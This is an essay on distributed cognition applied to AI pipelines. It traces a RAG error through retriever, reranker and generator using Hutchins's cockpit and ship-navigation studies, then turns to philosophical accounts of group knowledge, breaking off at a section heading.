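# Distributed cognition and what multi-component AI pipelines know

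## Pipelines, components and the idea of distributed cognition

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats people, together with their instruments and documents, as one system for holding and transforming information. Edwin Hutchins and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, developed it by studying crews on ships' bridges and in airline cockpits. Much of today's AI software is organized similarly. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, often works alongside other programs that search a document collection, sort the results and check what the model wrote. In larger systems, several models divide a job. When such a system gets something wrong, the people who run it have to work out which part to fix and what they mean by saying that the system "knew" the answer all along.

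A pipeline is an AI system in which several components each do part of the work and pass results on. A component is any part with its own input and output, whether a model call, a search index, a tool, or a fixed rule.

### One question through a retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a very common kind of pipeline. It finds passages relevant to a question and puts them into the input of a language model, which writes an answer from them. The model can then use material outside its training data, such as a firm's internal files. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG pipeline of a kind common in industry, ran it on thousands of questions and published examples of its mistakes. One question was which of two defendants in different courts, H. Price or G. Torres,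 received the longer prison sentence. According to the judgments, Price got eight years and Torres four.

Before anyone asks a question, a chunker splits the documents into chunks, short pieces of text that later components can handle separately. Here each chunk is 128 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and repeats 25 tokens of its neighbour, so that a sentence on the border has some chance of appearing whole in one chunk. The chunk boundaries don't depend on meaning. For a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the passage with the answer was in a chunk that referred to the Philippines only as "the country", and the search missed it.

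An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The vectors go into a database. When a question arrives, the same model converts the question too, and the retriever compares the question vector q with each chunk vector c by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The retriever takes a question and returns a short list of chunks, in this pipeline the eight with the highest scores, which included the passage with Price's sentence. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, points out that the answering model plays no part in this kind of search and only writes an answer from the retrieved material.

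The next component is the reranker, which in this pipeline is a second language model tuned for ranking. It can judge relevance more finely than the embedding model because it receives the question and the eight chunks together, whereas the embedding model processed them separately. The prompt forbids any explanation, so the reranker outputs only an ordering of the chunks. A rule then keeps the top five. Price's passage ranked sixth, seventh or eighth, so the rule dropped it.

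The generator received the question, the five surviving chunks and a standing instruction to answer from the context and to say when the answer is unknown. It answered that Torres's sentence was longer, at four years, and that the context did not mention Price's. This is wrong, and also odd, because the generator compared the two sentences while reporting that one was missing.

A verifier might have caught this error. Leung and colleagues' pipeline had none, though they list checks after generation among the remedies. A verifier receives the answer, usually with the question and some evidence, and returns a verdict or a correction. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a loop in which one model call writes a response and another evaluates it and provides feedback. Given the same five chunks, a verifier could have rejected the comparison as unsupported, but it could not have supplied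 the eight years.

The generator here was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small and now well out-of-date model. A current model would be more likely to decline to make the comparison. But the passage was already missing when the generator ran, so improving the generator alone would not recover it.

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, write this sort of arrangement as a directed graph. Each component i is a node that computes

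Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

where Xᵢ is its input, Yᵢ its output and Θᵢ its parameters, such as model weights and prompts. The input Xᵢ is the outputs of other nodes strung together, and only of those nodes whose link to i is switched on. A link can switch on or off depending on the question and on what has happened so far in the run. The formula is simple, but it fixes something that loose talk about "the system" tends to blur: a component has its input and its parameters, and nothing else. The Price passage was in the retriever's output, and for the generator it might as well not have existed.

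### Agents, routers and traces

Lee and colleagues call such arrangements compound AI systems. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory, which argued that better performance increasingly comes from systems of parts rather than single models. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". Chen and colleagues count agents as one ingredient of compound systems, but *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reserves the term for systems in which a practitioner specifies the order of work, and calls a system agentic when the model chooses the steps. "Pipeline" covers both kinds of system.

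"Agent" has no settled meaning either. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and gives a response. In the more common, narrower sense, an agent is a model that acts in steps. It requests a tool, such as a web search or code execution, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance. The difference matters when looking for an error, because an engineer can map a workflow's possible routes before it runs, but only the record of an agent's run shows which route it took.

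An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the pieces, and a subagent is an agent that receives one. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) covers, the orchestrator creates subagents during the run, gives each a role, a model, a set of tools and a prompt, and writes the final synthesis from their reports. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes subagents that each work in an isolated context window (the text a model can take in at once) and return their results to the main agent. Designers want this isolation because it keeps the bulk of the subagents' findings from overwhelming the orchestrator, but it also means that the orchestrator never receives what a subagent leaves out of its report. Agents in teams without a strict hierarchy can be isolated too. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents share neither reasoning nor chat history and exchange information only through messages or files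 in a common directory. A handoff is the passing on of work through a message or summary, without the full record.

A router chooses which model, tool or agent handles a request. It may send refund requests to one prompt and technical complaints to another, or easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Its output is tiny, often a single label, but it determines which documents and tools every later step can use.

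The trace is the recorded sequence of a run's steps. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, builds traces out of spans, one for each unit of work. Each span has a name, a start and an end time, and a pointer to the span that launched it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* extend the scheme to model calls. Software that follows them must record the type of operation and the provider, but recording the input and output messages is opt-in, partly because they are likely to contain private data. A trace without the messages may show that the generator took in 700 tokens and produced 40, but not what the text was. That trace would be almost useless for the Price question, since every step ran and none crashed.

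### The working system as the unit of study

Cognitive science has traditionally studied the individual mind, but *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) proposes studying whatever elements work together in a process. A colleague, a chart or a dial is part of the system if it plays a role in that process. Cognitive work may then be spread across the members of a group, between people and the material things around them, and over time, as the products of earlier work change how people do later work. Such a system can have properties that its parts lack. A crew can be dependable though each member is forgetful, and a group of experts can perform badly together. So the researcher asks both what people know and, in the paper's words, "how they go about using what they know".

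Hollan and colleagues offer distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition, not as the discovery of a special kind, so failing to find a group mind on a ship's bridge would not refute it. The perspective is worth adopting for AI systems only if analyzing the whole pipeline as one system explains successes and errors that a study of the parts would miss.

There are reasons to think that the idea of distributed cognition may apply to AI pipelines. Hollan and colleagues argue that social organisation is a kind of cognitive architecture because it largely determines how information flows through a group. In a pipeline, the connections between components play that role. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that keep memories and written procedures outside the model, where intelligence no longer sits in the model alone. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms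 Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) instead propose using theories of the individual human mind as blueprints for connecting several models.

The comparison has an obvious weakness. A navigator understands navigation, and can notice an odd number and ask a shipmate about it. A vector database can do none of this, and a language model in a fixed workflow can ask for help only if someone has built a way for it to do so.

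### Three things "the system knows it" may mean

After the wrong answer about Price, one engineer might say that the pipeline knew Price's sentence and another that it did not. Both could be right, because they may mean different things.

Information is recoverable if an inspector with full access and enough time could extract it from what the pipeline holds. It is represented if it appears explicitly in some component's input or output during the run, for example as a passage in a prompt or a line in a summary. It is usable if the pipeline, as built, can draw on it when needed to produce an answer or take an action.

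| Fact | Recoverable | Represented during the run | Usable for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres got four years | Yes | Yes, as far as the generator | Yes |
| Price got eight years | Yes | Yes, but only as far as the reranker | No |
| Price's sentence was the longer | Yes, by comparing two passages | No | No |

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, trace the distinction between recoverable and represented information to older AI architectures. Architectures such as Soar kept long-term memory separate from working memory, and a stored fact could influence a decision only after the program had fetched it into working memory. In these terms, a document collection is long-term memory and a prompt is working memory.

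A generator can still give a wrong answer when the facts it needs are in the prompt. In another of Leung and colleagues' cases, the prompt contained two companies' liability figures, but the generator wrongly added two numbers and reported one company's reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million.

Whether the pipeline can use a fact also depends on the question. If someone had simply asked what sentence Price received, the passage would probably have ranked near the top and the answer would have been correct. A correct answer doesn't prove that the fact came from the documents, since the generator may have learned it in training. Reading the stored documents shows whether a fact is recoverable, and a trace with full inputs shows whether any component represented it, but testing whether the pipeline can use the fact requires running it, preferably on several wordings of the question.

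The last row of the table raises the harder question of whether a pipeline can know something that no component represents. In that case the answer seems to be no, because the comparison followed from two passages that nothing ever put together. But suppose a hospital's router sends every question containing a patient's name to a small model with no internet connection, because the engineers found that it handles record lookups cheaply. Patients' names then never leave the building. The pipeline behaves as if it had a confidentiality rule, yet no prompt, document or line of code states one. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on one's theory of group knowledge. Either way, the next engineer to adjust the router for cost could remove the rule without knowing it existed.

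The other problem is finding the step at which a pipeline erred, which is difficult in the Price case even when every input and output is available. The reranker placed the decisive passage too low, the rule that kept five chunks instead of eight discarded it, and the generator compared two sentences when it had only one number, against its instructions. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the wrong answer, though a more careful generator would have produced "I don't know" rather than "Price". Which of them counts as the error depends on a rule for assigning blame, and that rule has to be stated before anyone can identify the faulty step.

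## Mapping where information is held and how it is passed on

Before engineers can apply a rule for assigning blame, they need to know what information each component had when it acted. Distributed cognition offers a way to find out. The researcher follows one piece of information from one medium to the next, noting what form it takes in each, what changes on the way and who can access it. Hutchins developed this method decades before RAG pipelines existed, so learning it requires a little knowledge of seamanship and aviation.

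*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes computation as the propagation of representational state across media. Representational state, which is what the researcher follows, is the form in which a piece of information exists at one point, such as a mark on a chart or a number that someone has just said aloud. The definition is deliberately broad, so the same terms apply to a pencil line, a phone call and a thought, and it leaves open what sort of processing goes on inside anyone's head.

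### Landing speeds in a cockpit

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, panels along the front and back edges that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and an aircraft that drops too far below it will stall, meaning the wing no longer produces enough lift. So the pilots have to move to the next setting before the speed falls below the minimum for the current one. They can't do it much earlier, because fast-moving air puts heavy loads on the flaps. The minimum speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they change from flight to flight.

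Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* traces these numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. His account is a stylised version of an airline's written procedure, but he had also watched crews on more than 100 flights and never saw one fail to set the speeds.

The process starts with the aircraft's weight, which a display on the fuel panel shows as, say, 121,600 pounds. One pilot flies, and the other, the "pilot not flying", handles most other tasks. The pilot not flying opens a booklet that has a page for every 2,000 pounds or so and props up the 122,000-pound page where both can read it. Among other speeds, the page lists a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud and the pilot flying reads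 them back. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. The crew does all this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time to spare.

After that, the crew hardly needs the numbers. As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first bug. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls out the next flap setting by name, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label.

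The printed page shows the weight and the speeds together, so a pilot who picks the right weight gets the right speeds without calculating anything. Anyone who looks at the page later can also see which weight the crew chose and compare it with the fuel panel a few inches above. Speech doesn't last, but it reaches a pilot whose eyes are busy, and the read-back lets the speaker catch a misheard number. A speed bug stays where a pilot put it, even through interruptions that would make someone forget a number.

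Bugs also let pilots check their speed by looking instead of doing arithmetic. Another bug, known as the salmon bug for its orange colour, marks the target speed on the final approach, and its base covers about ten knots of the scale. If the needle points at any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The pilot not flying has to speak up when the difference is more than five knots. The engineers chose the bug's width so that it would never hide more than one large tick mark, not to help pilots make this check.

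Hutchins concludes that speed bugs don't improve pilots' memory for speeds. They give pilots a different, easier task, and he argues that the cockpit does the remembering. Readers who dislike that wording can still accept that a complete theory of human memory would leave out most of what gets the right speed onto the dial.

Replacing one medium with another can discard information that nobody had listed. In many newer cockpits, manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a moving tape of digits, which gives the speed just as accurately. But Hutchins points out in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that a pilot can no longer tell from the corner of an eye whether the aircraft is fast or slow, because the tape looks much the same at any speed and usually omits the limits of the safe range. Pilots complained that the tapes made them uncomfortable but had trouble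 explaining why. Hutchins mentions at least one fatal accident linked to lost speed awareness on a tape display. In the 737-700, Boeing went back to a round dial, drawn on a screen. Hollan and colleagues think the designers had to copy the old instrument because they had no method for finding out which of its features pilots were using.

### One position fix on a ship

Hutchins's other main case is a navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, moving through San Diego harbour. *Review Symposium* (Keller, Bazerman and Latour, 1996), a set of three reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*, outlines the routine. Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the bridge. At a signal, they line up landmarks in an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, and read off each direction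 as a three-digit number. They report the numbers over a phone circuit to a recorder inside, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a protractor-like tool, lays the tool against the landmark on the chart and draws a pencil line along which the ship must lie.

In *Distributed Cognition*, Rogers and Ellis (1994) follow a bearing through a series of states: a remembered description of a landmark, a view through a sight, a voice on a phone, an entry in a log and a line on paper. If all goes well, the line has the same direction as the sighting, but who can get at the information and what they can do with it change along the way. The bearing taker can see the lighthouse but has no chart, the plotter has the chart but is not looking at the lighthouse, and everyone on the circuit can hear the number. Bazerman notes in his review that no one person is aware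 of everything going on at any moment. The mapping can proceed without settling whether the ship itself then knows its position, which is a question for theories of group knowledge.

Moving information from one medium to another can also do part of the calculation. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, describes how navigators get a ship's speed from two fixes three minutes apart. Three minutes is one-twentieth of an hour, and a nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards. With the distance d in yards and the speed v in knots (nautical miles per hour),

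v ≈ (d / 2000) ÷ (3 / 60) = d / 100

The navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance between the two fixes and moves them to the yard scale. They span 1,500 yards, and dropping the last two zeros gives a speed of 15 knots. Nobody writes the distance down. The same mark on the scale can be read as a distance or a speed, so a map of the process has to include the navigator's interpretation as well as the mark.

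### How a crew catches its errors

Two lines are enough to fix a ship's position, but navigators draw three. If all three are right, they cross almost at a point, and if one is wrong, they form a large triangle. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, remarks that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle. If the first two lines are correct, the third adds very little information about the position, but it serves as a check on them because it should pass close to where they cross.

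The teams need such tests. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found that they made a surprising number of errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected many errors. The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" rests on the judgement of two close observers, one of them an experienced navigator.

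Seifert and Hutchins think catching an error requires access to it (or to some sign of it), knowledge of what the right result would look like, and attention. Perspective matters too, because people with different jobs notice different things. A bearing taker may see a bearing only as three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction, and a direction that makes no sense is easy to notice on a chart.

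The navy's career path also helps, apparently by accident. Novices start with the simplest jobs, taking readings, and move up to processing them. Anyone who receives a bad number has therefore usually done the work that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Much of the checking happens informally, when people overhear one another and speak up about work that is not strictly theirs. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who checks whether the results make sense but does none of the calculations.

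These checks have drawbacks. Overhearing distracts people, and an evaluator who only watches is not available to calculate. A heavy workload causes more errors and leaves less attention for catching them. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that bearing takers would catch more of their own slips if they had a 360-degree compass display to remind them that the digits are directions, but that someone who knows what a reading ought to be may start to see that reading. Hutchins's computer simulations of communicating networks led him to conclude that more communication is not always better.

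Hutchins's paper on information flow counts a crew's opportunities to catch errors. Detecting an error, he writes, requires comparing two or more representations of the same thing. In the late 1980s a major airline changed how its crews entered a new altitude. Under the new procedure, one pilot sets the figure, announces it and points at the display until the other pilot reads it aloud. Hutchins counts each moment at which a pilot gets another version of the altitude as an opportunity to catch a mistake, and finds eight under the new procedure and four under the standard one. He reports no error rates.

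The comparison is only useful if the two versions can differ. If a crew opens the speed booklet at the wrong weight, the spoken numbers, the read-back and the speed bugs on both dials will all agree but be wrong. Only the fuel panel can reveal the mistake, because its figure doesn't come from the booklet.

### The crew that lost its gyrocompass

In normal conditions the bearing takers can read true directions straight off the scale, because a gyrocompass drives it. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, studied a crew that lost this instrument on the way into harbour. The sights then gave only relative bearings, which are angles from the ship's bow, and the team had to work out every true bearing from four numbers:

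true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading is the direction of the bow as read from a magnetic compass. Deviation is the error that the ship's own iron causes in that compass, and variation is the local angle between magnetic and true north. For example, a hypothetical relative bearing of 40 degrees, heading of 350, deviation of 2 and variation of 14 add up to 406, which is 46 degrees after subtracting 360.

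A fix needs three bearings, so calculating each one from scratch takes nine additions. But the last three terms are the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship holds its heading. If someone adds those first and passes on the total, the team needs only five additions. How the team divides the sum determines how much work there is, who has to remember what, and who has to wait for whom.

The crew had no plan for this and tried one arrangement after another before settling into a stable one. Hutchins argues that the division of labour came largely from small adjustments, as each person adapted to what the others were handing over, and only partly from conscious reflection. Bazerman notes that the improvised procedure quickly became a new routine.

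### The procedure, step by step

The same questions apply to software.

1. Choose one fact that the answer depends on, and list every medium that holds it during the run, from the source document to the final answer. Prompts, ranked lists, database rows and messages all count.
2. Write down the state of the fact in each medium, copying the actual text where there is any.
3. For each move from one medium to the next, write down the transformation and which component, person or rule performs it.
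4. Write down what the transformation discards. It is best to lay the input and output side by side, because, as with the airspeed tape, people's idea of what a step is for may leave out something that others rely on.
5. For each state, write down who or what can read it, and what else that reader has at the same moment.

The fifth step identifies the checks, since only a reader with two versions of the same fact can notice that they disagree.

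The table applies the steps to the pipeline that got the question about Price and Torres wrong. The last row adds a verifier that receives the question, the answer and the five chunks.

| Component | Transformation | State afterwards | What it discards | What can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Compares the question's vector with those of all the stored chunks | Eight chunks | Every other chunk, the text around each chunk, the similarity scores | Reranker |
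| Reranker and the rule that keeps five | Orders the eight chunks and cuts the list | Five chunks in order | Three chunks, any reasons for the order, how narrowly the sixth missed | Generator, verifier |
| Generator | Writes an answer from the question and the chunks | A few sentences | Facts it did not use; which chunk supports which claim, unless the prompt asks for citations | Verifier, user |
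| Verifier | Compares the answer with the five chunks | A verdict | Its reasons, unless the prompt asks for them | The software that releases or blocks the answer |

The first row includes Price's eight years, but the second does not. After that, no component has any version of that fact to compare with another. The generator and the verifier work from the same five chunks, like two pilots who set their dials from the same wrong page. By Hutchins's way of counting, this pipeline has one clear opportunity to catch a mistake, when the verifier has both a claim and the text that should support it.

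The table also suggests a second improvement. The retriever and the reranker rank the same eight chunks by different methods, and nothing currently compares the two rankings. A rule could flag any chunk that ranks near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Whether it would have flagged Price's passage depends on how the retriever ranked that passage, but the rule would take almost no work to try, since both rankings already exist.

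A state can also go out of date, and a map that covers a single run may miss this. Rogers and Ellis describe a group of engineers whose network software failed to stop two people from opening the same file at once, which could corrupt it. Their manager put up a whiteboard where everyone was to write which file they had open. The engineers knew the risk but often didn't update the whiteboard, especially when they needed a file only briefly, because doing so was not part of their actual work. Status fields, stored summaries and other records in a pipeline deserve some suspicion if the component that is supposed to update them doesn't need them for its own task.

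### Where the crew analogy fails

A pipeline is like a ship's crew in that information moves through it in a series of forms, and no part has all of it. They are less alike in how they catch errors. On the bridge, everyone on the phone circuit hears every bearing, whereas a pipeline component has only its own input, which doesn't show when a chunk is missing.

Crew members also notice silence. Rogers and Ellis retell a few seconds of cockpit video in which a message came in from air traffic control and the first officer expected the captain to say something, but the captain said nothing. The first officer glanced over, the captain eventually glanced back, and the first officer asked outright for the missing information. This worked because both knew the routine and each knew that the other knew it. In a fixed workflow, engineers have to write such expectations in by hand, so the workflow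 catches only the omissions they anticipated. For example, they might require at least one passage on each defendant when a question concerns two, and a return to the retriever if either is missing.

Seifert and Hutchins's conditions help to show what is missing. Knowledge may not be the problem, since a capable language model in the verifier's position probably knows a good deal about how search goes wrong, even though it never worked its way up from a junior post. It lacks access, because the eight chunks never reach it. Its attention depends on its prompt. Perspective is a less obvious worry. On a ship, people with different jobs look at a number differently. If an engineer uses the same model as reranker, generator and verifier, the components have different instructions but the same training, so they may well overlook the same things.

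A fixed pipeline also can't adapt as the crew did when it lost its gyrocompass. If the reranker goes down, the run stops or follows a fallback that someone wrote earlier. An agent is more flexible because it can try another tool, but other components don't adjust to that change unless messages go both ways.

AI pipelines are in one respect easier to study than cockpits or ship's crews. Hutchins chose cockpits partly because a researcher can directly observe many of the representations in them, which is impossible with a mind. A pipeline's intermediate states are nearly all text or numbers, and an engineer with full logging can read every one of them. The engineer can also change a single state and run the rest again, which no one could do with a ship's crew.

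### Criticisms, and Hutchins's turn to generative AI

The most common criticism of *Cognition in the Wild* was that it said a lot about charts and instruments but very little about people's bodies. Hutchins largely agreed. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* he calls the approach "oddly disembodied", and he went back to his navigation videos to study what the navigators did with their hands. Before they drew a line of position, they sometimes traced it in the air or on the chart to try out a set of landmarks. His 2010 paper also examines how navigators handled the dividers, and suggests that unusual tension in the hand can be a sign that the distance is unusual.

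The same point applies to software to a limited extent. The first version of the divider analysis followed the distance correctly but left out a cue that could prompt the navigator to look again. The similarity scores in the table may be a cue of this kind. When all eight are low, the retriever has probably found nothing useful, but the generator doesn't receive this information.

Hutchins's latest answer to the charge that he neglected the person draws on generative AI. In May 2024 he held a writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study (Paris IAS), whose *Edwin Hutchins* describes his project there. His 1995 book worked from the outside in, but he now wants to study the processes outside a person, those inside, and the interaction between them together. For the inside, he would replace the old picture of the mind as a manipulator of symbols with an architecture based on generative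 AI. He also stresses that culture shapes both the internal and external processes. The change is interesting because Latour read the 1995 book as claiming that computers are good models of social systems and poor models of human thought. But Hutchins is using AI to describe the human mind, and the project does not treat AI pipelines as cognitive systems in their own right.

Latour admired the book but had two objections that matter here. One is that Hutchins sometimes treated the world as a given, outside the system. The landmarks that the bearing takers sight are on the headland because engineers and mapmakers put them there with the chart in mind. We can make the same mistake if we start a map of a pipeline at the retriever. By the time a question arrives, someone has chosen the documents and decided how to split them, and in the typhoon example the search lost the name of the Philippines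 because of that split.

Latour also objects that Hutchins uses vague words such as "glue" and "tissue" for the way media fit together, instead of specifying the different kinds of coordination. Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) partly address this in *Channels and Substrates*. They treat every boundary between two media as an interface, whether or not a computer is involved, and describe each channel across it by its bandwidth (how much it carries in a given time), its precision, its directness and how well it suits the setting. They had people with headsets and wall displays in mind, but bandwidth and precision are easy to add to the table above. The reranker's output, for instance, has very low precision, because it leaves out a chunk that barely missed fifth place just as it leaves out a chunk with no relevance at all.

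Hollan and colleagues say that nothing can substitute for technical expertise in the field under study, and Hutchins held a commercial pilot's certificate and took airline training courses. Logging makes data much easier to collect from a pipeline than from a cockpit, but the fourth step of the procedure still takes someone who knows the subject. For example, a log will show that three chunks disappeared, but it takes a person who understands the question to see that one of them had the only number needed to answer it.

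## Deciding whether the pipeline as a whole knows something

Even a complete map of a run isn't enough to tell whether the pipeline knew the length of Price's sentence. That depends on what it takes for a system made of parts to know something, a question philosophers have long debated about committees, research teams and police forces.

The argument comes up in three situations, which most theories of group knowledge treat differently. A lost fact is one that some component represents but that never reaches the output. For example, the reranker received Price's eight years, but the generator did not.

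An undrawn conclusion follows from facts that different components hold, but no component represents it. Suppose an engineer replaces the Price pipeline with a small team of subagents. One reads only the judgment on Price, another reads only the judgment on Torres, and each saves the length of the sentence in its own file. If nothing opens both files, the team has all the information it needs to compare the sentences, but no component makes the comparison.

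An answer is unowned when the pipeline outputs a fact but no component has the grounds for it. Suppose the engineer adds one line of code that reads both files and prints the name next to the larger number. The team now correctly answers "Price". But each subagent has read only one of the judgments, and the line of code has read neither and compares the two numbers regardless of what they measure.

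A generator that guesses "Price" also gives a right answer without grounds. In the team, though, the grounds are spread across the members, while the guess has none at all. A good theory of group knowledge should distinguish the two cases.

### Distributed knowledge in logic

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, defines a sense in which the team does know the undrawn conclusion. The definition starts from a set of possibilities, or ways things might be. For each member i of a group G, let Rᵢ be the set of possibilities that i's information does not rule out. Then, for any statement φ:

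- member i knows φ if φ is true in every possibility in Rᵢ;
- the group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every possibility in R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, that is, in every possibility that no member can rule out.

Take the two subagents and, to keep the example small, only three possibilities. A is the true one.

| Possibility | Price's sentence | Torres's sentence | Subagent with Price's judgment | Subagent with Torres's judgment |
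|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 years | 4 years | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |
| B | 8 years | 10 years | Cannot rule it out | Rules it out |
| C | 2 years | 4 years | Rules it out | Cannot rule it out |

The subagent with Price's judgment knows that Price got eight years, but as far as it can tell, Torres may have got ten, so it does not know who got the longer sentence. The other subagent does not know either, because as far as it can tell, Price may have got two. Only A is consistent with the information from both subagents. Price's sentence is longer in A, so the pair has distributed knowledge that Price got the longer sentence.

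The definition of distributed knowledge assumes that the agents' information is pooled and doesn't describe how. The overlap of the two sets is the same whether or not the subagents ever share their files, so only experiments can show whether real agents combine what they hold. For an engineer, the definition gives an upper limit on what the pipeline can conclude from its components' information. If a conclusion isn't distributed knowledge, that information doesn't settle it, and the pipeline needs more documents rather than a new prompt or a new connection between components. If the conclusion is distributed knowledge and the pipeline still answered wrong, the information was sufficient and the pipeline mishandled it.

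The standard is also generous in assuming that every member draws every conclusion that follows from its information. In the original Price pipeline, the reranker had both passages in one prompt, so by this definition it knew by itself that Price got the longer sentence, although it only produced an ordering and may never have compared the two numbers. The definition also assumes that no member's information is false. If a typing error in the court file gave Torres fourteen years, the subagent that read it would rule out A, which is the truth, and pooling would lead to the wrong name.

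### Cognition without knowledge

None of this shows that the pair knows anything in the everyday sense. Hutchins went further and applied the word "know" to whole systems of people and instruments. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes Hutchins's reply to colleagues who asked whether he was stretching the language of the mind: "It's not a metaphorical extension at all." He reasoned that engineers had modelled the computer on organised groups of people, and psychologists had then remodelled the human being on the computer, so the vocabulary of mental events had suited groups from the start.

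It is easy to accept that a pipeline as a whole knows something in a weak sense of "know". If knowing something only means carrying correct information about it, then a computer can know things, and Vaesen thinks that even philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief would accept this. In this sense the Price pipeline certainly knew about the eight years, as did the filing cabinet at the courthouse.

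The philosopher of science Ronald Giere welcomed distributed cognition as a way of studying science. He counted the Hubble Space Telescope's detectors, computers, relay satellites and ground team as one cognitive system, because together they produce images that no group of people could produce without the equipment. But he wanted a stronger sense of knowledge, and he attributed knowledge and belief only to the system's human parts. He also thought it unhelpful to bring in a collective agent. His argument relies on common sense. A person with a desktop computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers much faster than one without, but it would be strange to say that the person and the computer together remember the answer, or regret having forgotten it.

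Vaesen thinks Giere ends up with the traditional picture he had set out to replace, in which a telescope produces data and a scientist produces knowledge from them. Suppose the telescope system captures data, sends them to Earth, puts them in a form that people can read, and turns them into knowledge. If only people can know, the last step happens entirely inside the scientist. But producing knowledge was supposed to be the job of the whole system, and if one part does the whole job, the others are no longer parts of that system. It would then be more natural to speak of the telescope and the scientist as two systems.

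The objection is weaker than it looks because it uses the same words for two different jobs. The scientist turns images into knowledge, while the telescope and the scientist together turn starlight into knowledge, which the scientist could not do alone. Giere himself replies, in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, that Vaesen misread the principle of parity between people and artefacts, which Giere rejects anyway.

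An engineer who only wants to study the pipeline as one system can avoid this dispute, because treating it as distributed cognition doesn't require claiming that it knows anything. Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, count an activity as distributed cognition if we would call the task cognitive when a single person did it, and if the process extends beyond the individual. Adding up a bill on a cash register qualifies. They treat distributed cognition as a relation between a system and a task, so a system can qualify for one task and not for another. They take no position on whether a research team has "some kind of hive mind". Finding the longer of two prison sentences is clearly a cognitive task by their test. The second condition fits less well, because a pipeline with no person in it has no individual for the process to extend beyond, unless a model can fill that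 role.

### What a group needs in order to know

Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, also draws on distributed cognition but, contrary to Giere, concludes that when people talk about the growth of scientific knowledge, they can mean a state of a social entity. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote the conditions that Bird set out in 2010. A group that knows things characteristically produces statements, which can be true or false. It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true, and it uses the statements in its actions or further thinking. Science meets these conditions through published papers, peer review, and the policies and later research that build on the papers.

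The conditions don't require any living person to know the fact. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich retells two of Bird's examples. Dr. Q., a recluse, makes a discovery and dies without showing it to other scientists. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone else forgets it. Bird holds that science knows what Dr. N. found, because other scientists can look up the paper, but not what Dr. Q. found.

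Jennifer Lackey disagrees about Dr. N. On her account, a group has a justified belief only if some of its operative members have that justified belief themselves. The operative members are the ones responsible for what the group believes, such as a corporation's board of directors. If no operative member has the justified belief, science is at most in a position to know what is in the forgotten paper.

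Her argument starts from the premise that if someone knows a thing, it should be rational for them to act as if it is true. So if science knew Dr. N.'s result, it would be rational for science to approve a drug whose safety depended on it. But the scientists who approved the drug would not know that the result existed, so they would be right only by luck.

### The finding that nobody read

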